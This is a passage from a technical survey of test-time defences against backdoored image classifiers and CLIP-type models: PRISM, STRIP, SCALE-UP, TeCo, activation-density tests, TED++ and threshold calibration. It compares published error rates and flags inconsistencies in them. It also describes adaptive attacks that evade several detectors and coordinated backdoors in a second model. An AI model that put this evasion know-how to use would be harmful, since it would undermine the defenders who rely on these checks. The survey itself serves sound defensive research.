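PRISM doesn't examine the suspect network's logits or weights, so its performance should not depend on how strongly that network has overfitted to the trigger. The results fit this. With 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned, the average attack success rate against PRISM was 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.1% on CIFAR-10, and 3.6%, 3.5% and 4.0% on GTSRB.

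### Clean-image attacks

Clean-image attacks are a useful test because the trigger can be an ordinary feature of an image. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes an earlier attack on classifiers that give each image several labels. That attack's trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker falsified the labels of training images that already contained all of them.

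Defences that perturb an image look for predictions that change in an unusual way. A trigger that is a natural feature survives perturbation as well as the features of any other object, so the prediction may behave normally. Defences that repair the network have a related problem if the network processes the trigger like an ordinary feature. PRISM compares the predicted label with the content of the image, which still works as long as the trigger doesn't make the image resemble the target class in CLIP.

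Xu and colleagues tested defences against two clean-image attacks, FLIP and GCB. On CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded 100% of the time against seven of the eight defences other than PRISM, and 69.4% of the time against the eighth, LPP. PRISM reduced GCB's success rate to 4.4%. The results for FLIP were more mixed. ScaleUp reduced its success rate to 0.1%, PRISM to 1.1% and LPP to 9.6%. Most of the evidence that checks relying on the suspect network fail against clean-image attacks therefore comes from GCB. Several of the researchers who developed PRISM also designed GCB, so tests on clean-image attacks designed by other groups would be valuable.

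An external check is less effective when the trigger contains real features of the target class. Xu and colleagues tested this by blending target-class content into CIFAR-10 images. PRISM reduced the attack success rate from 80.1% to 3.3% at a blend ratio of 30%, but only from 94.8% to 26.7% at 50%. At 50%, however, the target label is no longer clearly wrong, because half of the image comes from the target class, and a network without a backdoor also predicted that class for 33.6% of these images.

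### How many images PRISM flags

Attack success rates don't show how many clean images PRISM flags. An appendix to the paper gives error rates for five datasets. The miss rate counts only triggered images that fooled the suspect classifier, and the false rejection rate counts only clean images that it classified correctly. The averages over 11 attacks are:

| Dataset | Accuracy of CLIP alone (%) | Miss rate (%) | False rejection rate (%) |
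|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.8 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| MNIST | 43.6 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| GTSRB | 25.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |

The average miss rate on MNIST is probably too high because of a misprint. For one clean-label attack, CTRL, the paper gives a detection rate of 10.0% but an attack success rate of 0.0% with PRISM in place. If the detection rate was actually 100%, the average miss rate would fall to 3.1%.

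Other pairs of figures also conflict. An image that PRISM misses keeps the attacker's label, so the attack success rate with PRISM can't be lower than the share of triggered images whose attack succeeds and is missed. On GTSRB, for example, the warp attack succeeded on 70.7% of triggered images without a defence, and PRISM missed 6.1% of those successes. At least 4.3% of triggered images should therefore still reach the target class with PRISM, but the reported rate is 0.8%. The figures may come from different samples of images.

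All five false rejection rates exceed the 2.3% that the threshold would give for a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, the rate averages 3.6% over the nine attacks that alter training images, but is 12.2% for FLIP and 19.6% for GCB. For GCB on TinyImageNet, PRISM flagged 39.3% of the clean images that the suspect classifier had labelled correctly.

The false rejection rate over all clean images is probably higher still, because it includes images that the suspect classifier gets wrong. The second model is less likely to support wrong labels, so PRISM should flag a larger share of these images. For example, if the classifier were right on 92% of clean images, and PRISM flagged 5.8% of those and half of the rest, it would flag 9.3% of all clean images.

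### Separating detection from the second model's accuracy

PRISM can flag many clean images without losing accuracy because it replaces their labels instead of discarding the images. With GCB on CIFAR-10, the suspect classifier labeled 88.6% of clean images correctly, and PRISM flagged 19.6% of those, or 17.4% of all clean images. Rejecting every flagged image would have lost all of those correct labels. With PRISM's replacement labels, accuracy rose to 90.1%, so the second model must have labeled most of those images correctly too.

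A second classifier of reasonable quality can correct some of the first one's ordinary mistakes, so the increase in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of good detection. The ensemble reached an even higher accuracy, 94.7%, without any check for triggers, and attacks still succeeded 75.7% of the time.

Results on other datasets support this explanation. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 17 datasets, but two tables in the paper give different results for seven of them. The following figures are for a blended trigger on datasets where PRISM's results are the same in both tables.

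| Dataset | Suspect classifier's accuracy (%) | CLIP's accuracy (%) | Change with PRISM (points) | Attack success with PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.5 | 13.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.8 | 25.1 | −4.9 | 2.5 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0 | 41.4 | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 86.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 68.7 | 88.8 | +8.9 | 1.6 |
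| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | 26.6 | 87.3 | +1.9 | 2.9 |
| STL10 (objects and animals) | 64.8 | 97.1 | +33.4 | 1.4 |

On STL10, the owner could replace the suspect classifier with CLIP and reach 97.1% accuracy, so a defence that keeps the suspect classifier has little value. PRISM is most useful for tasks such as SVHN and GTSRB, where the owner needs the suspect classifier because CLIP performs poorly. On these tasks, PRISM kept the attack success rate low but reduced clean accuracy. The pet breeds are an exception to the general pattern. PRISM improved accuracy there by only 1.9 points, although CLIP was far better than the suspect classifier.

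The accuracy of the second model also affects what the owner should do with flagged images. On GTSRB, PRISM flagged about 6.7% of all clean images after the suspect classifier had labelled them correctly, and average accuracy fell by 4.6 points, so the second model must have mislabelled at least two-thirds of those flagged images. For a specialised task like this, sending flagged images to a person would be safer than using the second model's answer.

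### What each part of PRISM contributes

Xu and colleagues removed parts of PRISM one at a time and chose the best settings for each version. The table shows averages over the 11 attacks, again as clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Version | CIFAR-100 (%) | GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 71.4 / 0.2 | 92.3 / 3.4 |
| Without online updates | 70.8 / 5.0 | 87.9 / 23.7 |
| Without visual prototypes | 69.8 / 2.1 | 84.3 / 8.5 |
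| Without skewness correction | 71.1 / 0.5 | 91.6 / 2.8 |

Online updates and prototypes matter most on GTSRB, where the text anchors fit the images poorly. Without online updates, a patch attack there still succeeded 41.2% of the time.

The skewness correction makes little difference here, and on GTSRB removing it slightly lowered the attack success rate. The correction's main benefit is that the defender, who has no triggered images for tuning, can use the same base coefficient for every task. With the correction, Xu and colleagues found that −2 worked best on all four datasets they tried. Without it, the best value was −2 on CIFAR but −3 on GTSRB.

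PRISM with CLIP took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, processing ImageNet images one at a time. Xu and colleagues also tried larger vision-language models that generate text, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7b. For these models, the text score of a class is the log-probability that the model begins its answer with the first token (a word or part of a word) of the class name.

The larger models took longer and did not consistently improve the defence. On SVHN, Qwen classified 64.5% of images correctly by itself, compared with 13.4% for CLIP. But attacks succeeded 3.6% to 8.0% of the time when PRISM used Qwen, compared with 0.8% to 1.8% when it used CLIP. The second model therefore doesn't need to be accurate by itself for good detection, as long as it represents images well enough for the prototypes to separate the classes.

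### Whether the second model is trustworthy

PRISM assumes that the second model does not share the suspect classifier's backdoor. This is plausible for a public copy of CLIP, but *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider can plant a backdoor while adapting CLIP to a customer's task. An attacker can also exploit an unmodified CLIP by writing the name of the target class on the image.

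Xu and colleagues tested PRISM with a backdoored second model, using a patch attack on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor in the second model | Attack success rate with PRISM (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Different trigger | 0.8 |
| Same trigger, different target class | 0.0 |
| Same trigger and same target class | 100 |

When both models have the same trigger but different targets, the trigger moves the second model's prediction away from the suspect classifier's label. This lowers the margin, which makes the trigger easier to detect. If the targets match, the trigger raises the margin and PRISM accepts the label. To exploit this, an attacker would have to coordinate the backdoors in both models, which is difficult if the owner gets them from unrelated suppliers.

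A second model is harder to choose for a specialised task, because a general model may be too inaccurate and a specialised one may come from an unknown source. Xu and colleagues tested this on LC25000, a set of microscope images of tissue. The suspect classifier reached 98.7% accuracy on clean images, while CLIP reached only 53.7%. QuiltNet, a vision-language model for tissue images, reached 75.2%, but the researchers had given it the same backdoor as the suspect classifier.

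| Second model used by PRISM | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Backdoored QuiltNet | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| QuiltNet after a check by CLIP | 95.8 | 4.5 |

In the last arrangement, PRISM first uses CLIP to check QuiltNet's answers, then uses the filtered QuiltNet to check the suspect classifier. This recovers most of the accuracy lost by using CLIP directly, and only CLIP has to be free of the backdoor. The evidence comes from a single dataset with one shared trigger, so it is unclear how well the arrangement would work when CLIP can hardly distinguish the images.

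## Detectors that do not use the margin

PRISM needs a second model that the attacker has not tampered with, and MMDF needs access to the network's internal layers. A defender who lacks these, or who wants a second test that fails on different triggers, can use a detector that alters the image and checks how the network's prediction changes. Other detectors check whether the internal activations fit the predicted class.

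Most studies of these detectors report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered images. If clean and triggered scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 misses about 59% of triggered images when it wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, and about 33% when it wrongly rejects 5%.

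### Blending the image with other images

A strong trigger often works whatever else the picture contains. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests for this by blending the incoming image with clean images from a held-out set. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with other digits gets several different labels. With the attacker's small square in the corner, the blended 8 is labeled 7 every time, because 7 is the target class.

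STRIP makes N blended copies, 100 in most of the tests, and measures how undecided the network is about each one. If p_ni is the softmax probability of class i for copy n, the statistic is

H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i p_ni · log₂ p_ni.

H is the average entropy of the network's predictions for the copies. It is 0 when the network puts all its confidence in one class for every copy, and it can't exceed 3.32 with ten classes. STRIP flags the image if H is at or below a threshold.

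The defender chooses a false rejection rate, which determines the threshold. Gao and colleagues compute the entropy H for clean images, fit a normal distribution to the values, and set the threshold at the percentile equal to the chosen rate. For one CIFAR-10 network, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false rejection rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27, close to the published value of 0.28.

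Each row below comes from 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

| Dataset and trigger | Chosen false rejection rate (%) | Threshold | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 3 | 0.058 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, small square | 1 | 0.026 | 1.85 |
| MNIST, heart shape | 1 | 0.0235 | 0 |
| MNIST, heart shape | 0.5 | 0.0057 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
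| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues write that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the miss rate below 1%, but the square trigger on MNIST is an exception. For the same trigger, at a false rejection rate of 0.05%, the threshold calculated from the bell curve falls below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP would flag nothing.

STRIP is based on the idea that a clean image's label changes from copy to copy, but H averages the uncertainty within each copy and never compares the copies. Suppose a network assigns ten copies to ten different classes, each with 99.9% confidence and the rest on one other class. H is then only 0.011, so STRIP would flag the image even though no two copies have the same label. The entropy of the averaged probabilities would be close to the maximum of 3.32. The test can therefore fail when a network stays confident on blended copies,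 which may help explain why STRIP's results vary so much between networks.

STRIP's results vary a great deal. Gao and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with about 300,000 weights. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested STRIP on a much larger ResNet-18, with a false rejection rate between 5% and 6.5%. It detected at most 15.6% of triggered images in any of six attacks, and only 0.1% when the trigger was a white 3 × 3 patch and every class except the target was a source. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught more in that case, so the clean images must often have had lower entropies than the triggered ones. Blending at equal weight halves the strength of the patch, which may have stopped it from activating the backdoor.

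Three other groups tested STRIP against the *BadNets* patch attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-family networks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) report an AUROC of 0.989 in *SCALE-UP*, Liu and colleagues 0.790, and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) 0.641 in *TED++*. The patches, poisoning rates and blending weights may all differ. A defender can't assume that a published STRIP score will hold for another network, even on the same dataset and against the same kind of attack.

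STRIP can also miss triggers that work only on certain source classes. Such a backdoor depends on the features of those classes as well as the trigger, and blending disturbs both. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven source classes. The trigger caused it to classify 98% of source images as "horse", but only 12% of trucks and 20% of ships. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender would need triggered images to find a threshold that separates the two. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective without such images.

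The warp also defeats STRIP. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.475 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing.

STRIP's running time depends on N, the number of copies it makes of each image. On GTSRB, ten copies were enough to separate all the tested images into clean and triggered, and they added 6.1 milliseconds per image to the normal prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. A defender who has no triggered images can choose N by raising it until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies stops changing much.

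### Brightening the image

STRIP needs the full list of probabilities. Guo and colleagues designed SCALE-UP for a defender who sees only labels. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, with values above 1 reset to 1, and counts how often the label survives:

SPC(x) = (number of brightened copies with the same label as x) / 5.

A high scaled prediction consistency (SPC) suggests that an image may contain a trigger. Multiplying an image's pixel values by 11 raises every colour value above 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the maximum, so all but the darkest parts turn white or a saturated colour. The network then usually assigns a clean image a different label. In two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, one with a patch trigger and one with an input-specific trigger, confidence on clean images fell as the multiplier rose, while confidence on triggered images stayed fairly stable.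 In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell for both kinds of image.

Guo and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified model, in the limit where the training set contains as many poisoned images as clean ones. Attackers usually poison 10% of the training set or less, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

SCALE-UP needs no clean images, but predictions for some classes are more stable under brightening than for others, so it wrongly rejects some clean images from those classes. A second version, for defenders who have clean images, adjusts the score (SPC) using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean scores for the predicted class. The printed formula is SPC − μ/σ, but the usual standardisation is (SPC − μ)/σ, so the released code is worth checking before reimplementing the method. With 100 clean images per class, the adjustment raised the average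 AUROC over six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet.

Five multipliers give only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. This limits the choice of false rejection rate. If 8% of clean images keep their label at all five brightness levels, the highest threshold that flags anything rejects 8% of clean images. More multipliers would give finer steps, but clean images that keep their label at every level would still be rejected.

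In tests from 2023, SCALE-UP looked much steadier than STRIP, which had an average AUROC of 0.758 on CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP reached 0.925 on the warping attack. Two years later, Le and colleagues measured only 0.725 for SCALE-UP against that attack on CIFAR-10, and 0.301 on GTSRB. Its average over nine attacks was 0.768 on CIFAR-10 and 0.604 on GTSRB. Le and colleagues point to the upper limit on pixel values as a weakness, because brightening an image can alter the trigger. For instance, a white patch can vanish into its background when the bright pixels around it also turn white.

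An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the network to give brightened triggered images their correct labels. Guo and colleagues tried this with a patch on CIFAR-10, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. A small amount of random noise sharply reduced the resulting backdoor's success rate, so adding noise to every incoming image would weaken this particular attack.

SCALE-UP adds little delay if the network can process the brightened copies together. Guo and colleagues found that it slowed prediction by about 5%. A remote service that charges per query would charge for five more queries for each image.

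### Comparing many kinds of corruption

TeCo, the label-only detector of Liu and colleagues, measures a difference in how triggers and clean features respond to image damage. A trigger may survive some kinds of damage and break under others, while the features of a clean image tend to fail at similar levels of damage, whatever the kind.

1. Apply one kind of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at severity 1, and raise the severity step by step up to 5.
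2. Record the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does.
3. Repeat this for 15 kinds of corruption.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 records, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

With only five corruptions, a clean image might give the records 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45. STRIP and SCALE-UP would have trouble with a trigger that breaks easily, but TeCo can still work as long as the trigger doesn't break under every corruption.

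Liu and colleagues tested TeCo in 2023 on seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, and reported an average AUROC of 0.943. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, TeCo flagged an average of 12% of clean images and missed 4% of triggered ones. (They label the miss rate "FRR", which Gao and colleagues use for the false rejection rate.) For SSBA, an attack with a nearly invisible input-specific trigger, TeCo flagged 20% of clean images and missed 3% of triggered ones. These error rates are optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack using the triggered images.

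TeCo can run without clean images, but it needs some to work well, because a defender who has none must guess the threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1. At that setting, TeCo correctly classified about 79% of images as clean or triggered, on test sets with roughly equal numbers of each. Accuracy ranged from 92% on GTSRB to 65% on Tiny ImageNet with conventional convolutional networks.

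Liu and colleagues also built attacks that train the network to react to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. They conclude that this training weakens the attack, and it did weaken the patch attack, whose success rate fell from 95% to 30% at one setting. But SSBA at the same setting still succeeded 91.7% of the time, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.8% and TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591. An attacker would probably accept the lower accuracy in exchange for being harder to detect. The same attack did not evade TeCo on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

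TeCo's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it requires. If an image keeps its label under every corruption, TeCo has to make 75 corrupted copies and classify each one. Lowering the maximum severity reduces this number, often with only a small loss of accuracy. Dropping most kinds of corruption works less well because the method depends on having a variety of them.

These label-only detectors have done worse in recent tests. In PRISM's comparison, attacks on GTSRB still succeeded nearly half the time against both SCALE-UP and TeCo.

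### Modelling the activations of each class

A defender who can read the network's internal layers can test an image without altering it. In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed comparing the image's activations with those of clean target-class images and those of images that carry an estimated trigger. Both the trigger estimate and the target class t come from an earlier check of the model.

1. Insert the estimated trigger into the clean images of every class except t.
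2. Run these images and the clean images of class t through the network, and record the activations in the layer before the logits.
3. For each class, fit a density model to its activations. The model is a mixture of bell curves that gives high values where the class's activations are common.
4. When an incoming image gets the label t, calculate its likelihood under every density model.
5. If the model for class t gives the highest likelihood, accept the label. Otherwise, flag the image and name the class with the highest likelihood as its source.

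The estimated trigger often looks nothing like the real one. Li and colleagues expect it to work anyway, because both patterns make the network give the same wrong answer and so probably activate the same units in the deep layers. The test has no threshold to set, which is convenient but prevents the defender from choosing the false rejection rate.

For three triggers on CIFAR-10, each with one source class or with nine, the results were:

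| Trigger | Sources | Detected (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Source class named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | one class | 99.2 | 0 | 83.9 |
| Chessboard | nine classes | 99.97 | 0 | 69.5 |
| Single pixel | one class | 98.1 | 0 | 77.3 |
| Single pixel | nine classes | 94.5 | 0 | 63.2 |
| White patch | one class | 98.5 | 0 | 86.1 |
| White patch | nine classes | 99.9 | 0 | 89.5 |

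The test used about 900 clean images, all from the target class, so it could easily have missed a false rejection rate of 0.3%. The choice of layer matters more for clean images than for triggered ones. When applied four convolutional layers earlier, the test still detected 99.97% of images with the white patch from nine source classes, but it also flagged 8.5% of clean images.

These figures apply only after the model check has succeeded, and a density test can't protect a classifier whose backdoor that check missed. Li and colleagues left out cases in which the check failed or named the wrong target class. They also matched the trigger estimator to the attack, using one method for the chessboard and another for the pixel and the patch. A real defender doesn't know which to use. Neural Cleanse, the estimator used here for single pixels, missed most single-pixel backdoors in the earlier comparison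 with MM-BD.

### Reversing the shift in activations

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, use the estimated trigger to undo the backdoor's effect. They observe that a trigger pushes the activations of different images in a similar direction. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the activations of a unit near the output had clearly different distributions for the same images with and without the trigger, while in a clean network the two distributions almost coincided.

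The correction works like resetting a scale that starts at the wrong number. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that subtracts a stored mean m from each unit's signal and divides by a stored standard deviation √v. Suppose that a trigger adds a pattern ε to the average image of the source class, and that a unit has input weights w. The trigger then moves the unit's average signal by w·ε. If it doesn't change the spread, replacing m with

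m* = m + w·ε

brings the activations of triggered images back to where clean images of the source class would put them. If the trigger multiplies the spread by a factor r, the stored variance v must also become r²·v. (The published formula has r in place of r², which would not make the two variances equal.) The trained weights stay as they are.

A theorem shows that this should restore the right answer, at least for a simple two-class network with one hidden layer and normally distributed data. The network must classify more than half of each class correctly, the attack must succeed more than half the time, and the trigger must not increase the spread. Under these conditions, the network assigns more triggered images to their source class as the correction brings the two distributions closer together. Real networks have many layers and non-linear units, and the defender has only an estimate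 of ε.

For test-time detection, the defender keeps both the original network and the corrected copy. If the original predicts the suspected target class and the copy predicts another class, the disagreement suggests a trigger, and the copy's prediction is the likely source class. This method resembles MMDF but needs an estimate of the trigger. Because it compares labels instead of margins, it also misses a trigger that still makes the corrected copy predict the target class. Li and colleagues advise correcting a network only after a check has found a backdoor, because unneeded repairs can lower its accuracy on clean images.

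### Following an image through the layers

A triggered image starts with the features of its source class and ends with the target label, so its representation has to move from one class to the other somewhere in the network. TED, a 2024 method, looks for this move. In each layer, it sorts the defender's clean images by their distance from the incoming image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. For a clean photograph of a bird, another bird should be near the top of the list in most layers. If the image is a frog with a trigger that makes the network predict "bird", the nearest bird may be far down the list until the last layers.

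Ranks ignore distance, so with few clean images, a triggered image can lie far from all of them and still have a bird as its nearest neighbour. In October 2025, Le and colleagues introduced TED++, which adds a distance limit to address this weakness.

1. For each class, take the clean images nearest to the incoming image in a given layer, using half of the images available. With five per class, this means three.
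2. Find the largest distance between any two of them, and use the largest value over all classes as the limit τ for the layer.
3. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther away than τ, replace the rank with the worst possible one, the total number of clean images.
4. Collect the ranks from all layers in a list R.
5. Rebuild the list as R̂, using only the main patterns in which the ranks of clean images vary together. Flag the image if the squared difference ‖R − R̂‖² exceeds a threshold θ.

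Suppose the defender has 50 clean images, τ is 12 in some layer, and the nearest clean bird image is at a distance of 20. If no other image were closer, TED would record a rank of 1, which would not reveal the trigger. TED++ records a rank of 50 because the distance exceeds τ.

Le and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to compare five detectors on nine attacks, and gave TED and TED++ five clean images per class. The table shows AUROC. The TaCT attack has one or a few source classes, and SSDT combines restricted source classes with a trigger that changes from image to image.

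| Detector | CIFAR-10, nine attacks | GTSRB, nine attacks | TaCT on CIFAR-10 | SSDT on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.691 | 0.771 | 0.460 | 0.492 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.497 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.888 | 0.837 | 0.834 | 0.485 |
| TED | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.686 | 0.925 |
| TED++ | 0.967 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

IBD-PSC, also from 2024, amplifies signals inside the network instead of pixel values. It beat TED++ on several attacks without restricted source classes, including the blended pattern and the warp on CIFAR-10. TED++ helps most on the attacks in the last two columns. A trigger with few source classes depends on the image around it, so detectors that expect the label to persist under alteration can miss it, but the image still has to change class as it passes through the layers.

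Le and colleagues do not report false rejection or miss rates, but some can be estimated from their other results. Every CIFAR-10 score for TED and TED++ is a multiple of 0.0004, or 1/2,500, as 50 clean and 50 triggered images would produce. They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered images caught with the share of flagged images that really carry a trigger. For TaCT, the F1 score is 0.9524. If there were 50 images of each kind, this score is possible only if all 50 triggered images were caught and 5 clean images were wrongly flagged, which is a false rejection rate of 10%. The same calculation for SSDT gives a false rejection rate of 18%.

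The AUROC for TaCT was 1.000, so some threshold would have separated the images without error, but the defender could not find it from the clean images alone. As with MMDF, one likely reason is that the defender uses the same clean images twice, here to learn the normal patterns and to set θ, which makes θ too low.

The published F1 averages for TED++ are also too high. The nine F1 scores average 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and 0.914 on GTSRB, but the tables list 0.958 and 0.941. The AUROC averages are correct.

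More clean images improve TED++, though it can work with very few.

| Clean images per class | TED on CIFAR-10 | TED++ on CIFAR-10 | TED on GTSRB | TED++ on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

If the clean set lacks some classes, TED++ treats an image whose label is missing from the set as a member of the most likely class that the set contains. With 40% of the classes missing, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880. On TinyImageNet, with five images per class, TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.892 over four attacks but only 0.792 for SSDT.

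Le and colleagues claim more than the tests support when they argue that a triggered image always takes a different path through the network from a clean one. Two of the nine attacks were designed to make clean and triggered images hard to separate by their internal features, and TED++ still scored 0.996 and 0.931 against them on CIFAR-10. But none of the nine was trained specifically to keep its images inside the distance limits.

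### Varying the text in an image-text model

If the classifier is an image-text model such as CLIP, the defender can change the class descriptions instead of the image. BDetCLIP, a method from 2024, compares an image's similarity to descriptions that fit each class with its similarity to descriptions that don't. A clean image should match the fitting descriptions better. The similarity changes less for a triggered image, because the trigger ties it to the target class whatever else the text contains. The test needs the similarity scores and a set of suitable descriptions, so it doesn't work on an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of classes.

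### Choosing a second test

The best second test depends on what the first one misses. MMDF did worst on the chessboard trigger, which it failed to detect in some GTSRB networks. STRIP would add little, since it detected at most 8% of chessboard images in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Their density test detected over 99% when it had a good estimate of the trigger. TED++ would be better for a defender who has no such estimate and is more worried about a trigger with a single source class. A defender who sees only predicted labels has to choose between SCALE-UP and TeCo, and should first measure the false rejection rate on their own clean images.

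| Method | Access needed | Clean data | Extra work per image | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | all class probabilities | images for blending and for the threshold | 10 to 100 predictions | few source classes, warps, some larger networks |
| SCALE-UP | labels | none, or about 100 per class | 5 predictions | few source classes, several triggers on GTSRB, attacks trained on brightened images |
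| TeCo | labels | none to run, some for a good threshold | up to 75 predictions | many false rejections, one adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 |
| Density test | internal activations | 100 per class, plus target class and estimated trigger | one likelihood per class | backdoors that the model check misses or misidentifies |
| Activation correction | the whole network | a small set, plus target class and estimated trigger | one prediction by the corrected copy | poor trigger estimates |
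| TED++ | internal activations | at least 2 per class, preferably 5 or more | distances to all clean images in every layer | high false rejection rates with few clean images, high cost in very deep networks |
| BDetCLIP | image-text similarity scores | class descriptions | comparisons with extra text | unsuitable for ordinary classifiers |

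## Setting the threshold from clean images

MMDF rejected several times as many clean images as intended, so the actual false rejection rate can differ from the nominal one. The actual rate depends on which and how many clean images the defender uses to set the threshold, and on what the defender assumes about their scores.

The following procedure works for any detector that gives suspicious images higher scores.

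1. Choose the false rejection rate, α, before looking at any scores. The examples below use α = 0.5%.
2. Divide the clean images into three parts at random, but keep related images, such as frames from one video, in the same part.
3. Fit the detector with the first part. For MMDF, this means choosing the activation caps.
4. Score the images in the second part, choose a null model for the scores and calculate the threshold.
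5. Apply the threshold to the third part and count the flagged images. At a true rate of 0.5%, 1,000 clean images produce five false alarms on average, and 11 or more only slightly over 1% of the time.

If the check in step 5 fails, the defender needs new images for the next check, because adjusting the threshold until the check passes on the third part would mean fitting it to those images.

Scores from the fitting images can be useless for setting a threshold. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in detecting backdoors in GUI agents, which are programs that read a screenshot and click or type as instructed. One of its scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal state lies from the average clean state, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the method estimates the spread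 from fewer than 2,048 screenshots. Those screenshots therefore all have exactly the same distance, so their scores contain no information about how new clean screenshots vary.

### Four ways to calculate the threshold

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the n clean images in the second part, and let S be the score of an incoming image. The table gives four rules for α = 0.5%.

| Method | Flag the image if | What it assumes about clean scores |
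|---|---|---|
| Fitted Gaussian | S > mean + 2.576 × standard deviation | they follow a bell curve, including in the upper tail |
| Median and MAD | S > median + 2.576 × 1.4826 × MAD | the same, but a few wrong scores do little harm |
| Empirical quantile | S exceeds the k-th smallest clean score, where k is 0.995·n rounded up | n is large enough to show how often high scores occur |
| Conformal p-value | p ≤ 0.005, where p = (1 + number of clean scores ≥ S) / (n + 1) | the new clean image comes from the same source as the others |

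The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their own median. If the scores are normally distributed, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) points out that a single extreme score can move the mean by any amount, while the median remains usable until half of the scores are wrong.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, MAD needs about 2.7 times as many images as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well.

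A defender can combine these methods. Beatrix, a test-time detector from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), uses the median and MAD to measure how far an image's internal features deviate from those of clean images in the same class. It then sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the clean images' total deviations, such as the 95th, so the threshold doesn't depend on the features following a bell curve.

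### The cost of a wrong tail

The Gaussian rule extrapolates from common scores to rare ones. With 200 clean images, only one score on average lies in the top 0.5%, so there is little data in that region and the assumed Gaussian determines the threshold.

The table shows what happens when the defender calculates the threshold as if clean scores followed a bell curve, but they actually follow a Laplace distribution. The Laplace distribution is also symmetric, but it has a sharper peak and longer tails. The values are for a clean set so large that sampling error is negligible.

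| Intended false rejection rate (%) | Actual rate with mean and standard deviation (%) | Actual rate with median and MAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The Gaussian rule rejects almost exactly the intended share of clean images when the target is 5%, but 2.6 times the intended share when the target is 0.5%. A defender who tested the rule only at 5% would not see this error.

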